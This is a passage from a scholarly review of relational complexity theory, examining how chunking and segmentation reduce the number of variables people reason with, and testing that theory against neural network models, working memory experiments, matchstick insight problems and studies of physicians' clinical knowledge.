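| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.0 | 6 | 3 |

When a chunk combines two or three inputs, almost every setting of those inputs needs its own value, so the chunk merely renames the settings. With four or five inputs, the columns of the chart are so short that some columns must repeat, so the chunk needs fewer values than there are settings. But forming that chunk involves five or six variables, which is the problem chunking was supposed to solve.

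A randomly chosen relation on six binary inputs is unlikely to contain a useful chunk. A chunk of three inputs would save one binary variable if it needed four values or fewer, and the chance of that is about 4 in 10 million. There are 20 ways to choose the three inputs, and the chance that any of them works is below 1 in 100,000.

Taking more steps does not make these relations manageable either. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions of n binary inputs need circuits whose size grows roughly as 2ⁿ/n. When n is large, each extra input nearly doubles the number of steps, whereas for parity it adds only one.

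Relations that people care about are usually far from random. Thornton examined functions from real circuits and found that many combine two parts, each with a symmetry. A symmetry is a change to the inputs that leaves the output the same. Such regularities can make input settings interchangeable. People designed those circuits, though, so this is only weak evidence about the relations a neural network might learn.

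### Why general reductions do not settle the matter

Even the coin-flip function can be split into steps within the limit if only the number of variables counts. The eight settings of the first three inputs can be numbered from 0 to 7, and so can those of the last three. Each numbering relates four variables, and a final table relates the two numbers to the output. No information is lost, but the final table has 64 arbitrary cells, as many as the original, so the difficulty now lies in the table's contents rather than in the number of variables.

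Halford and colleagues discuss a similar trick with event symbols. If the event "John played tennis at the school" gets its own symbol, JTS, the ternary relation becomes a list of pairs: JTS and John, JTS and tennis, JTS and school. Any relation can be recoded this way, but they argue that this doesn't make every task binary, because someone must first process the person, the game and the location together to know which symbol applies. A simpler code, such as JT for John and tennis, fails if John played tennis at both the school and the park. They also find it implausible that people would have a suitable code ready for a task they have never seen.

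This is a good answer for someone meeting the facts for the first time, but it is incomplete. A person could form JT from John and tennis, and then form JTS from JT and the school. Each step relates only three things. But this method is useless for most purposes because it needs too many symbols. Ten variables with ten values each would need up to ten billion symbols. An intermediate variable helps when most of the information that went into it can be discarded, as in parity, where the running result never needs more than two values.

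The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce held that three-place relations cannot be reduced to two-place ones, but that relations with more places can be reduced to three-place ones. His example was a sale, which relates a seller, a buyer, an object and a price. He split it into two facts, that the seller makes a certain transaction with the buyer and that this transaction is a sale of the object for the price. The transaction is an event symbol that links the two facts.

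In 1954 Willard Van Orman Quine seemed to show the opposite when he described how to translate a theory, whatever predicates it uses, into one with a single two-place predicate. The two results are compatible because they allow different methods of reduction. Quine's method adds new objects that stand for combinations of the old ones. Peirce would have objected that joining three pairs at a single event is itself a three-place relation.

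Peirce's way of counting is more useful for human reasoning, because making a new symbol and joining relations at it both take effort. It also suggests that three is a natural minimum. People who can relate three variables can in principle work through a relation of any size, provided that they can find the intermediate variables and keep track of their values, which may be impossible in practice.

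The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem makes a comparable promise for continuous quantities. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of n variables, each within a limited range, can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), where q runs from 0 to 2n.

The inner functions φ transform each variable separately, and the outer functions Φ transform the sums of the results. For example, a slide rule multiplies y and z by adding their logarithms and then reversing the logarithm. For six variables, the general formula uses 13 outer functions and 78 inner ones. Adding two numbers is a ternary relation, so the theorem seems to split every continuous relation into ternary steps.

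In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued that the theorem was irrelevant to networks that learn. The inner functions are generally far from smooth, and the outer functions may be just as hard to learn as the function the formula represents, because they depend on it. Both points apply at least as strongly to people. A person following the formula would have to remember sums that mean nothing outside it, and a small error in one could spoil the answer.

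There is also some experimental evidence that the contents of a relation matter even when its arity stays the same. Phillips and Niki showed people short lists of pairs and then asked whether a test pair had been on the list. One list had the form AB, CD, EF, in which either item is enough to identify its pair. Another had the form AB, AD, CB, in which identifying AB takes both items. Both lists are binary relations with three pairs, and the second has fewer different items, yet studying it produced more brain activity in parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal regions. The effect appeared with letters, numbers and shapes. This result only hints at a difference in difficulty, because errors and response times changed little and the groups were small, with scans from six people in the first experiment.

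### The charge that chunking and segmentation are loopholes

Pascual-Leone's charge that chunking and segmentation are loopholes has some force, because almost any relation can be split in some way. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Halford and colleagues give the first move with four discs a complexity of eight, and Pascual-Leone thought it should be ten. People solve the puzzle anyway, which Halford and colleagues attribute to chunking and segmentation. Pascual-Leone objected that their theory has no explicit rules for when these happen.

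The authors replied that they had given such rules in their principles of chunking, and that the reduction technique offers an objective way to find a task's effective complexity. They said the core of their method is the principle that people cannot process sources of information one after another when those sources interact. They added that in several areas, including children's understanding of balance scales and of other people's minds, the method had predicted effects of complexity before anyone observed them.

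Their treatment of proportion shows why this is not quite enough. Pascual-Leone counted six units in a/b = c/d, because the two ratios and the comparison between them add to the load of the four terms. They replied that the load depends on what the person does. Someone asked whether 4/8 equals 12/24 can work out that each ratio is 0.5 and then compare the results, without relating more than three variables in any step. They still call proportion quaternary, because planning or understanding this procedure requires all four terms.

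That account of proportion is sensible, but the four terms interact, and the person has still processed them one pair at a time. Parity shows the same thing with any number of variables. So the core principle cannot be a general rule, because it holds only when the person has no suitable intermediate variable. The reduction technique doesn't supply a general rule either, since Halford and colleagues limit it to procedures "available to human performers", and only experiments can show which procedures those are.

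Pascual-Leone also proposed testing people of different ages on many versions of one task, each with one more variable than the last. If capacity stops growing once children can relate four variables, at about age 11, older participants should do no better. Pascual-Leone reported that performance kept improving until late adolescence. The reply was that 11 is only a median age, that the limit is soft, and that people with enough capacity may still lack the knowledge a task requires. Each of these points is plausible, but together they make it hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

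Phillips, one of the three authors, had already warned in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks* (1997) that a lack of formal analysis threatened to make the theory less useful, and proposed borrowing a method of analysis from database design. Phillips applied the method to tasks in which children pick the odd one out, and classed the simple version as binary and a more abstract version as ternary. Phillips therefore predicted that children would not manage the abstract version until a median age of five, though they could do the simple one earlier. If most three-year-olds passed the abstract version, a defender of the theory could still say that they had chunked, but would have to explain why the analysis had not included that chunk beforehand.

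## Conceptual chunking and the relations it hides

Conceptual chunking recodes several variables as fewer, usually one. It lets a driver relate a dial reading of 60 kilometres an hour to the speed limit or the state of the road without also having to relate distance and time.

Miller's chunks were units of memory. Someone who knows the word "cat" can remember the letters c, a and t as one item and spell them out again later. A conceptual chunk is a unit in a relation, so a person needs to be able to reason with it but doesn't need to recall its contents. Sometimes they can't recall them, because a chunk such as 60 kilometres an hour corresponds to endless combinations of distance and time.

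Halford and colleagues give three principles of chunking:

1. A chunk functions as a single entity in a relation, either as an argument or as the symbol that names the relation.
2. A person cannot represent relations between the items inside a chunk.
3. A person can represent relations between the chunk and other items, or between the chunk and other chunks.

They add that a chunk forms only through experience that always maps the same elements onto it. Velocity meets this condition, because 120 kilometres in two hours is 60 kilometres an hour on every journey. If a game gave the same pair of cards a new name in each round, players would have nothing stable to learn. Chunking is therefore a form of learning and takes time.

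### From velocity to force

Once a person treats velocity (V = s/t, distance over time) as a single value, they can define acceleration as A = (V₂ − V₁)/t, where t is now the time the velocity took to change from V₁ to V₂. They can then treat acceleration as a single value too, and define force as F = MA, where M is mass.

| Concept | Relation | Variables with chunks | Variables without chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
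| Velocity | V = s/t | 3 | 3 |
| Acceleration | A = (V₂ − V₁)/t | 4 | 6 |
| Force | F = MA | 3 | 7 |

The last column is higher because each velocity has its own distance and time. Halford and colleagues argue that people can keep building higher concepts in this way without relating more than four variables at once. They also think one of the main functions of expertise is to supply chunks that reduce the load while keeping a concept's important features.

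Suppose a car with a mass of 1,000 kilograms covers 20 metres in two seconds and, later, 60 metres in three seconds. Its velocities are 10 and 20 metres per second. If the change took five seconds, the acceleration was 2 metres per second squared and the force was 2,000 newtons. Someone thinking only about mass and acceleration can see that a car twice as heavy would need twice the force, but not how the force would change if the second distance were 120 metres. The second velocity would then be 40 metres per second, the acceleration would be 6 metres per second squared and the force would triple. To work this out, the person has to break acceleration down into the two velocities and the time between them, and then break the second velocity down into distance and time.

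### Which relations disappear

Let r(a, b, c) be a relation among three variables. If a person chunks b and c, the relation becomes r(a, b/c), where the slash marks the chunk. Halford and colleagues say that the person can then no longer directly access the relation between b and c or the three-way relation. The relation between a and the pair as a whole remains.

In the restaurant example, a diner might chunk money and the importance of the occasion into "the kind of evening". The diner still knows which restaurant suits a special evening. But while using this chunk, they can't consider whether important occasions tend to come just after payday, which is a relation between the two chunked variables. They also can't consider whether the occasion would matter less if they had less money, which is part of the three-way relation.

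It is less clear what happens to the relation between the restaurant and money alone. Money no longer has an argument place of its own, so the diner can't vary it while holding importance fixed. But Halford and colleagues note that features of the chunked variables can still influence the choice.

Counting the groupings of variables before and after chunking gives a rough idea of how much a chunk can hide. Five variables form 26 groupings of two or more: ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the full set of five. In general, n variables form 2ⁿ − n − 1 such groupings. If a person chunks three of the five variables, only three units remain (the chunk and the other two variables), and these form four groupings.

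Of the 22 groupings that disappear, four lie entirely inside the chunk. The other 18 combine one or two of the chunked variables with one or both of the variables outside, as the question about force and the second distance did. The principles of chunking cover only the relations inside a chunk, so they leave out most of the losses in this count.

The count is only an illustration. It assumes that a person has no access to the separate variables in a chunk, and it treats every grouping as equally important, although many may contain no useful information. In parity, for example, only the full set of variables contains useful information.

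Reopening a chunk restores access to the relations it hides, but the limit that made chunking necessary still applies, so a single decision still cannot involve more than about four variables. In the table, the limit is exactly four.

| Variables | Groupings of two or more | Groupings left after chunking to four units | Groupings too large for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 7 | 120 | 11 | 29 |
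| 10 | 1,013 | 11 | 638 |

With five variables, a person who opens and closes chunks in turn could consider every grouping but one. With ten variables, well over half of the groupings are too large to consider, however skilled the person is at reopening chunks.

Chunking can also hide what two chunks have in common. If a person chunks the shouting and the hitting separately in "John shouted at Tom, which caused Tom to hit John", only the fact that one event caused another remains. The same would be true if John had shouted at Tom and then hit him, although that is a different story. Halford and colleagues' model of analogy compares two such stories one level at a time. It first matches the causes and effects, then opens the chunks and matches the people. A built-in bias towards pairing the same people throughout prevents it from treating the two stories as equivalent.

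### Losing track of the particular case

Chunking can also discard the values in a particular case. Someone who unpacks a velocity of 60 kilometres an hour can recover the rule that the distance in kilometres is 60 times the number of hours, but not the distance or time of the journey. To work out the distance, they need to learn the time from another source.

Reopening a chunk can restore a relation without restoring the values of its variables. That is enough for someone who needs only the general concept of velocity, but someone asked about a particular journey may have permanently lost its distance and time.

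In the simplest case where chunking loses nothing, a role has only one possible filler. Halford and colleagues give the example of Jenny, who is the mother of Tom, Mary and Jill. The mother is the same in every pair, so "mother of" can become "child of Jenny", a relation with one argument. If Sue and her son Peter join the set, the mother varies and this chunk no longer works.

### How the tensor model forms chunks

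In Halford and colleagues' neural network model, chunking reduces the number of units needed to represent a relation. The model multiplies vectors for the relation's name and arguments to form a tensor, an array of numbers with one axis for the name and one for each argument. For a small example that omits the name, let John be (1, 0) and Tom (0, 1) on one set of units, and let Mary be (1, 0) and Wendy (0, 1) on another. Multiplying the vectors for "John loves Mary" puts a 1 in the top left cell of the array, and multiplying those for "Tom loves Wendy" puts a 1 in the bottom right.

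| | Mary | Wendy |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 |

The model reads out the first row, which is Mary's vector, when the input is John, and it reads out Tom when the input is Wendy. The array can therefore be read in every direction. But a list that records only that John and Tom love someone, and that someone loves Mary and Wendy, doesn't show who loves whom.

The array needs more units for each added argument, but not for each added fact. By the earlier formula, n^(a+1), a ternary relation with vectors of length 16 needs 16⁴ = 65,536 units and a binary one needs 16³ = 4,096. Chunking two arguments of a ternary relation into one therefore cuts the number of units by a factor of 16, provided the chunk's vector is no longer than the others.

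The model can form the chunk by adding the two vectors, joining them end to end, compressing their product or assigning a new vector to each combination. Joining them end to end produces a vector of length 32, so the array needs 8,192 units. Half of these bind a to b, half bind a to c, and none bind b to c. This explains why Halford and colleagues list both the relation between b and c and the three-way relation as inaccessible, but say that b and c can still influence a. Joining the vectors end to end amounts to splitting a table into two smaller ones, which can lose information, as described earlier.

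To reopen a chunk, the model recovers the separate vectors and computes the full array again, so the saving lasts only while the chunk is closed. Halford and colleagues also compare reopening to the way many concepts develop, starting as undivided wholes and only later separating into variables. But a person developing such a concept has no earlier, fuller representation to go back to, so they have to discover the variables.

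Chunks can contain other chunks. In *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development*, Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012) applied the model to "Mary believes that Ken resents that Jim gave Mary a ticket". At the top level, what Mary believes is a single chunk. Inside that chunk, what Ken resents is another chunk, which contains Jim giving Mary a ticket. The model can move up or down one level at a time, and no level has more than three arguments. But no level contains both Mary the believer and Mary the recipient, so no single level represents that they are the same person.

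The formula probably overstates how many units the model needs. Halford and colleagues report simulations with vectors of length 16 in which they deleted up to 93.75 percent of the units from a network for quaternary relations. Even with 65,536 units left, the same number as in an intact network for ternary relations, the network reliably distinguished stored facts from others. The results depended on how many facts the network stored for its size. They fit the idea of a soft limit, but they weaken the argument that people must chunk because a larger relation would need too many units.

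### Chunks in time

Shastri and Ajjanagadde's time-slot model is one of several synchronous oscillation models. When it represents "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in step with those for the role of lover. The units for Mary fire at a different moment in the cycle, in step with those for the role of loved person.

John Hummel and Keith Holyoak put the number of separate moments at four to six, close to the earlier estimate of five. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest that a network might relate as many as ten entities if it tolerates some interference between them.

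Hummel and Holyoak's model also has units that stand for a whole proposition. A unit for "John loves Mary" can fill the role of the thing known in "Sam knows that John loves Mary". Chunking the proposition this way saves time slots instead of units, because the chunk needs only one slot in the cycle, whereas John and Mary would each need their own.

The two designs show that chunking could help a network stay within its limits, but they don't show that people's chunks work in either way. Both designs map each argument to its own part of the representation, which is a direction in the array in one design and a moment in the cycle in the other. Halford and colleagues recognise that networks without this mapping may have different limits.

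### Does a chunk have to hide its contents?

Tony Plate built a network of that kind, and in *Chunks, bindings, STAR, and Holographic Reduced Representations* (1998), a commentary on the original paper, defended its ability to form chunks. The model combines vectors by circular convolution. This starts with the same products as the tensor model, but then adds them in groups so that the result is no longer than the original vectors. For vectors x and y of length n, numbering the elements from 0, element j of the result is

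z_j = Σ x_k · y_(j−k),

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and negative positions count back from the end of the vector. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have nine products, which add up in groups of three to give (5, 6, 1).

To represent "John loves Mary", Plate combines the vector for the lover role with John's and the vector for the loved role with Mary's, then adds the results to a vector for love. This produces a single vector of ordinary length, which can fill a role in a larger relation such as "Sam knows that John loves Mary". Plate therefore argues that every vector in the model is already a chunk. The same vector also records who loves whom, whereas Halford and colleagues need one representation of the fact to show its structure and another to use it as a chunk.

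Halford and colleagues had doubted that such a model could form chunks, partly because they thought a chunk would not be similar to its parts. Plate replied that adding the vectors for John and Mary to the chunk makes it similar to both.

Plate also found faults in two of their own methods. If the model forms chunks by joining vectors end to end and then stores Monday/tennis and Tuesday/soccer together, the result is the same as if it had stored Monday/soccer and Tuesday/tennis. If it uses circular convolution, it loses the order of the parts, because combining b with c gives the same result as combining c with b. Plate considers both faults minor, since other operations avoid them.

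The authors' reply accepts that Plate's vectors function as single entities and can enter into relations with other items, but denies that they are conceptual chunks, because they still represent the relations inside them. On this view, chunking must reduce the number of variables and so lose information. It must also group cases for a reason, as velocity does, whereas Plate's vectors for two different cases would coincide only by accident. The authors accept that someone could add a chunking mechanism to Plate's model.

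The reply defines a conceptual chunk partly by the loss of access to the relations inside it. A compact code whose contents can still be read is therefore not a chunk, so it cannot be a counterexample to the claim that chunks hide relations. Only experiments on people can settle whether the units they reason with are chunks in this sense.

Plate's model is good evidence that a compact code can keep its contents, but access to them is imperfect. Reading John out of the vector gives only an approximation, which a separate clean-up memory has to match to a known item. Plate suggests that the limit on human reasoning might come from the number of role-and-filler pairs that one vector can hold reliably. Such a limit would be soft and would be higher for dissimilar items, so people might relate more variables when the values were easy to tell apart.

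The models also differ in how many units they need. A tensor has units for every possible fact. With 1,000 possible relation names and 1,000 possibilities for each of three arguments, there are a trillion possible facts. Plate points out that someone storing one fact every second for a century would fill only a small fraction of the space. In the commentary, Plate gives this fraction as 3.15 percent, but a century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the correct figure is about 0.3 percent, which strengthens Plate's argument.

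In Plate's model, adding an argument does not lengthen the vector, so chunking would not save units as it does in a tensor. Halford and colleagues object that the clean-up memory also needs resources, and could need more than a tensor if the model had to store most of the possible facts. Plate's calculation suggests that this case is unrealistic. The argument that network size imposes a limit of about four variables therefore depends heavily on the choice of network.

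### Three things taken two at a time

A person can also treat several elements as a single chunk for one decision and separate them again for the next. Halford and colleagues used this idea to explain why young children sometimes succeed at tasks that seem to require a ternary relation, which most children cannot manage until about age five, according to the theory.

Gentner and Rattermann challenged this explanation in a commentary published with the 1998 paper. They had shown children two rows of three objects, each arranged from largest to smallest. A child watched an adult put a sticker under an object in one row, then looked for a sticker under the corresponding object in the other. The adult's objects were one size larger, so the adult's middle object was the same size as the child's largest. To find the sticker, the child had to match objects by position and ignore matches in size.

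Three-year-olds chose correctly 43 percent of the time and five-year-olds 82 percent. When the experimenters called the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby, three-year-olds reached 84 percent. They still got 57 percent right with new objects and no labels.

Halford had suggested that a child could treat the chosen object as one unit and the other two as another, which would require only a binary relation. Gentner and Rattermann found this implausible because the child would have to regroup the objects whenever the choice changed, and would sometimes have to chunk the largest with the smallest, leaving out the middle one. They also found it hard to see why three labels would help a child considering only two units.

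*Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* replies that people routinely chunk whatever they don't need for the current decision. Given A, B and C, a child can compare A with the chunk B/C, then unpack the chunk to compare B with C. The reply estimates that this chunking would give about 67 percent correct answers, which it says fits what three- and four-year-olds can do without extra support.

That estimate fits Gentner and Rattermann's results poorly, since they were well below 67 percent without labels and well above it with them. The labels may have made the task easier by letting children match one name at a time, but that does not explain why some of the benefit remained when the labels were gone. The experiment is a problem for the theory's account of children, though it provides little evidence about adults' ability to relate many variables.

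The reply also states that a person cannot treat three things as A and B/C if one decision depends on the relations among all three. For example, someone placing John between Tom and Stan cannot chunk John with Stan, because that removes a relation needed for the decision.

The educational psychologist John Sweller, another commentator, was not sure that chunking makes any relations inaccessible. People who practise velocity problems learn to recognise each type. If they know the velocity and the time and want the distance, they multiply. They learn the known quantities, the goal and the solution as one unit, separate from the units for other types. An expert who has a unit for each type can find any of the three variables from the other two without considering how all three are related.

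This is a good reason not to assume that an expert who answers correctly has reopened a chunk. It is less convincing as an objection to the claim that chunking makes relations inaccessible, because the learned units cover only familiar questions. For example, someone without a ready procedure has to go back to velocity, distance and time to work out that velocity triples if the distance rises by half and the time falls by half.

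Separate procedures also become less useful as relations grow. A relation among ten variables has ten questions of the simplest kind, each with a different variable missing. A procedure for answering just one of them would take up to nine values as input, which would exceed the limit unless the person could divide the procedure into smaller steps.

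## Whether people can reopen a chunk

Halford and colleagues call the relations inside a chunk temporarily inaccessible, which assumes that people can reopen the chunk later. Whether they can do so probably depends on how they acquired it.

The heat index, for example, combines air temperature and humidity into one number. A heat index of 41 degrees can come from an air temperature of 32 degrees with 70 percent humidity, or about 36 degrees with a little under 50 percent. A student who worked out the index from both measurements last week has a recently built chunk and can easily go back to them. A forecaster who learned the calculation thirty years ago, and has used only the index since, has a long-used chunk and may need time to reconstruct the calculation or may be unable to. A runner who has only seen the index in a weather app has a ready-made chunk and nothing in memory to go back to.

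### Getting one item out of a pair

Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, tested whether people hold the contents of a chunk in mind or hold only a label and look up the contents when needed. They showed 32 students eight colours for 0.4 seconds, arranged in four pairs. A second later they marked one position, and the student chose which of two colours had been there. In some blocks of trials the pairs stayed the same, so that red might always appear above black. In others the computer shuffled all eight colours on every trial. Another 32 students did the task with letters, which formed the words GO, HI, BY and ME in the blocks with fixed pairs.

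Students remembered more when the pairs were fixed, but they took longer to answer. Their correct responses took 1,291 milliseconds on average with fixed pairs of colours and 1,108 with shuffled ones. With letters, the times were 1,474 and 1,300 milliseconds.

Students also answered questions about the top colour of a fixed pair 79 milliseconds faster than questions about the bottom one. With shuffled colours, the difference was only 9 milliseconds. Huang and Awh infer that students unpacked each pair in a set order. A longer search through more memories would not explain the gap between top and bottom, because students have the same number of colours to search in both cases.

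Two further experiments, with 40 people each, limited how long people had to answer. The table gives the estimated number of items people knew out of eight, corrected for guessing.

| Items | Time to answer | Fixed pairs | Shuffled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2.5 seconds | 4.10 | 2.76 |
| Colours | 1 second | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Letters | 2.5 seconds | 5.16 | 3.43 |
| Letters | 0.875 seconds | 2.37 | 2.14 |

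With little time, people gained almost nothing from knowing the pairs. This is good evidence that the extra items were out of reach at first and became available within a second or two, which is what "temporarily" should mean. But if people had held only labels for unopened pairs, they would have scored close to zero under the short time limit, and they actually knew more than two items. They probably opened some pairs in time or held a few colours directly.

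People may have chunked the shuffled colours too. *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory* (2026) reanalyses data from people who saw six colours and reported them all in any order. It finds strong evidence that they grouped the colours, although nobody had taught them any pairs. Huang and Awh may therefore have compared well-learned chunks with improvised ones.

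### What happens to the parts

If a label replaces the items in a chunk, chunking should leave more room in memory for other items. Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory*, tested this by giving 20 students three rows of three consonants to remember, one letter at a time. Sometimes one row was a well-known acronym. Students remembered the later rows better when the first row was an acronym than when all three rows were random, but an acronym in the last row did not help them remember the earlier rows.

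Thalmann and colleagues explain this by the order of events. A person first takes in the letters separately, then recognises the acronym, retrieves a compact version of it from long-term memory and drops the letters. That frees capacity for what comes next, but if the acronym is in the last row, its letters have already interfered with the earlier rows. In a later experiment with 32 students, an acronym in the middle row helped with the row before it as well as the row after, so people can undo some of the interference if they recognise the chunk early enough.

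An acronym still took up more capacity than a single letter, since students remembered the other rows even better when the first row contained one letter instead of an acronym. Thalmann and colleagues raise the possibility that people do not completely remove the separate letters from working memory. In that case, some of a closed chunk's contents would remain accessible.

*Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* casts doubt on whether small chunks close at all. Its recognition experiments with two-word chunks strongly favoured redintegration, in which people keep the words as separate items and use long-term memory to repair them when they answer. On this account, there is no closed chunk to reopen, and knowing a pair helps people remember that pair but frees little or no space for other words. Redintegration is harder to reconcile with the slow responses in Huang and Awh's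 experiments, though those used different materials and a different test.

All these experiments used lists, so their results apply only partly to relations. Someone who remembers the label GO can recover both letters because the word has only one spelling, whereas no one can tell from a heat index or a velocity alone which values produced it. Recovering red and black also doesn't require working out how one depends on the other. The experiments therefore support the claim that people take extra time to get back to the parts of a chunk, but they don't test whether people can then reason about the relations among those parts.

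### Chunks that people do not think to open

People may also fail to reopen a chunk because it never occurs to them to try. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, studied this with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver has to make true by moving one stick. For VI = VII + I, the answer is to move a stick from the VII to the VI, which gives VII = VI + I. For XI = III + III, it is to turn the X into a V by sliding one of its two sticks, which gives VI = III + III.

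Knoblich and colleagues call VII a loose chunk because its parts (V, I and I) are meaningful on their own. They call X a tight chunk, since a slanted stick means nothing in arithmetic, and predicted that tight chunks would be harder to take apart. Both equations require the solver to accept that a number can simply change, so the comparison isolates the effect of the chunk fairly well.

The table gives median solution times in seconds. People had five minutes for each problem, and Knoblich and colleagues counted an unsolved problem as 300 seconds.

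| Participants | Loose, first time | Tight, first time | Loose, second time | Tight, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students in Hamburg | 40 | 140 | 33 | 42 |
| 38 people in Munich | 43 | 104 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 78 students in Chicago | 61 | 300 | 45 | 18 |

At least half of the Chicago students failed to open the tight chunk in five minutes, although its parts were in plain view. Yet one encounter with such a problem removed the difficulty. Students whose second problem used different numerals in a different order solved it in a median of 17 seconds, compared with 16 for those who saw the same problem again, so the improvement did not come from remembering the particular equation.

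That encounter often included help, because the experimenters told people the solution when time ran out. So the result shows that one demonstration can be enough to open a chunk that a person could not open alone, but not that people who fail will eventually succeed without help.

These results give no sign that chunks get tighter with use. The Hamburg students recognised Roman numerals faster than the Chicago students (457 milliseconds against 561), and they also opened the tight chunk sooner. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is only a hint. It seems to matter more whether the parts mean anything to the person.

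By that standard, velocity is hard to classify. It should be a loose chunk because distance and time are both meaningful, but neither is visible in the number 60. Similarly, the three ones in the binary number 111 are not visible in the digit 7, which Knoblich and colleagues give as an example of a tight chunk. The phrase "kilometres an hour" helps because it names the variables, though not their values. The heat index is given in degrees, which do not name its variables.

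Knoblich and colleagues also doubt that people take chunks apart deliberately, and suggest that they do so in response to persistent failure. If that is also true of concepts, someone whose chunk gives acceptable answers may never take it apart, even when an answer depends on something hidden in it. Applying the suggestion to concepts is speculative, because taking apart the Roman numeral X means seeing two sticks, whereas taking apart the concept of velocity means recalling how three variables are related.

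### Physicians who fold away their biomedical knowledge

Clinical concepts are a closer match to conceptual chunking, because they cover causes and effects that depend on one another. *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) gives the example of a drug user with a high fever, shaking chills, sweating and a fast pulse. A medical student may reason through how bacteria got into the blood and why the body failed to eliminate them, while an internist thinks "septic condition". Schmidt and Boshuizen call this knowledge encapsulation, in which a few broad concepts replace many detailed statements and the links between them, and explain just as much.

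Physicians say little about biomedical processes when they diagnose a case aloud. In *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin (1988) asked whether physicians have lost this knowledge, have it but cannot apply it, or have made it part of their clinical concepts. They gave 15 students and five physicians a case of pancreatitis on 48 cards. Participants thought aloud as they read the cards, offered a diagnosis and then described the disease process that would explain the case.

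The physicians gave the most extensive explanations, so they had not lost the knowledge. The overlap between the concepts people used in explanation and in diagnosis also rose with experience, from 0.149 for the least experienced students to 0.562 for the physicians. Boshuizen and colleagues take this as evidence of folding. The overlap could also have risen if physicians had repeated their clinical concepts when asked to explain, but that would not account for the greater length of their explanations. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, reached the same conclusion with the same combination of methods.

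Schmidt and Boshuizen's 1993 experiment suggests the opposite. They gave 120 people, including 24 internists, a 270-word description of a patient with an infected heart valve. Participants studied it for between 30 seconds and three and a half minutes. They then had unlimited time to write down what they remembered, a diagnosis and the underlying disease process. The internists wrote short explanations however long they had studied the case. One internist with 11 years of experience produced ten statements and never mentioned bacteria, while a fourth-year student produced 42 statements.

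So asking physicians to explain a case does not reliably make them unfold what they know. Perhaps they think a short answer is enough. In *Examining the stability of experts' clinical case processing*, de Bruin, van de Wiel and colleagues (2005) tested a related idea, that experts write little because they are less motivated to report everything they remember. The researchers gave participants instructions designed to raise or lower that motivation, and the experts still processed the cases in folded form.

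A more specific instruction did have an effect in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing* (Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005). Kidney specialists, students and novices received cases made up of laboratory results, and in one condition they had to elaborate on every result. This improved recall only for the specialists. Physicians seem to work below the level of their usual concepts when a task forces them to deal with each detail, and the details then seem to mean more to them than to students. But the study measured how much of the case people remembered, which is only indirect evidence that the specialists had recovered the relations among the results.

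Unfolding also seems to take time. Van de Wiel, Boshuizen and Schmidt (2000), in *Knowledge restructuring in expertise development*, found that experts gave less detailed explanations when they had less time to study a case. The shorter time lowered the quality of advanced students' explanations but not of the experts'. This resembles the pattern with colour pairs, on a longer timescale, in that the expert has the broad concept at once and adds detail if there is time. The finding conflicts with the 1993 result, in which study time made no difference to the internists.

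The recall results conflict too. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) repeated most of the 1993 experiment with four cases, and the experts remembered more than the students instead of less. The researchers could not explain why these experts had processed the cases in more detail, but concluded that experts can easily represent a case in either folded or detailed form.

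Physicians still appear to have access to individual symptoms when they use folded concepts. Rikers, Loyens and Schmidt (2004), in *The role of encapsulated knowledge in clinical case representations*, asked family doctors and medical students to judge whether items were related to a case. The doctors did best on folded concepts, but they were also faster and more accurate than the students on symptoms taken word for word from the case description.

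On balance, physicians can reopen many of their clinical concepts, though they often don't, and the evidence is inconsistent about what prompts them to. These experiments don't support a stronger conclusion, because none of them tested access in every direction, for example by asking how the patient's pulse would change if the infection had spared the heart valve. A physician could recite a disease process learned at medical school and still be unable to answer that question.

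The other reason is that explaining a case may not involve opening a chunk. Vimla Patel and colleagues have proposed that biomedical and clinical knowledge are two separate worlds. If so, a physician who explains a case draws on a second body of knowledge without opening the clinical concept. In 1988, Boshuizen and colleagues found some support for separate origins, since even the least experienced students used clinical knowledge before they had learned all the relevant science. They concluded that the two kinds of knowledge start out separate and merge with experience. If someone learned the clinical concepts on the wards without the science, those concepts might not contain any science to unpack.

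Cases outside a physician's specialty would be a good place to look for chunks that can no longer be reopened, because a heart specialist may last have studied kidney disease decades ago. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found that specialists use folded concepts for such cases much as they do in their own field. Counting folded concepts does not show whether the specialists can still unfold them.

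### Chunks that arrive ready-made

Sorting the experiments by the origin of the chunk shows a gap.

| Study | Chunk | Origin | Where the parts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Awh | Colour pairs | Recently built | In memory, from the same session |
| Huang and Awh | Two-letter words | Long-used | In memory, as spelling |
| Thalmann and colleagues | Acronyms | Long-used | In memory, as spelling |
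| Knoblich and colleagues | The numerals V and X | Long-used | In view |
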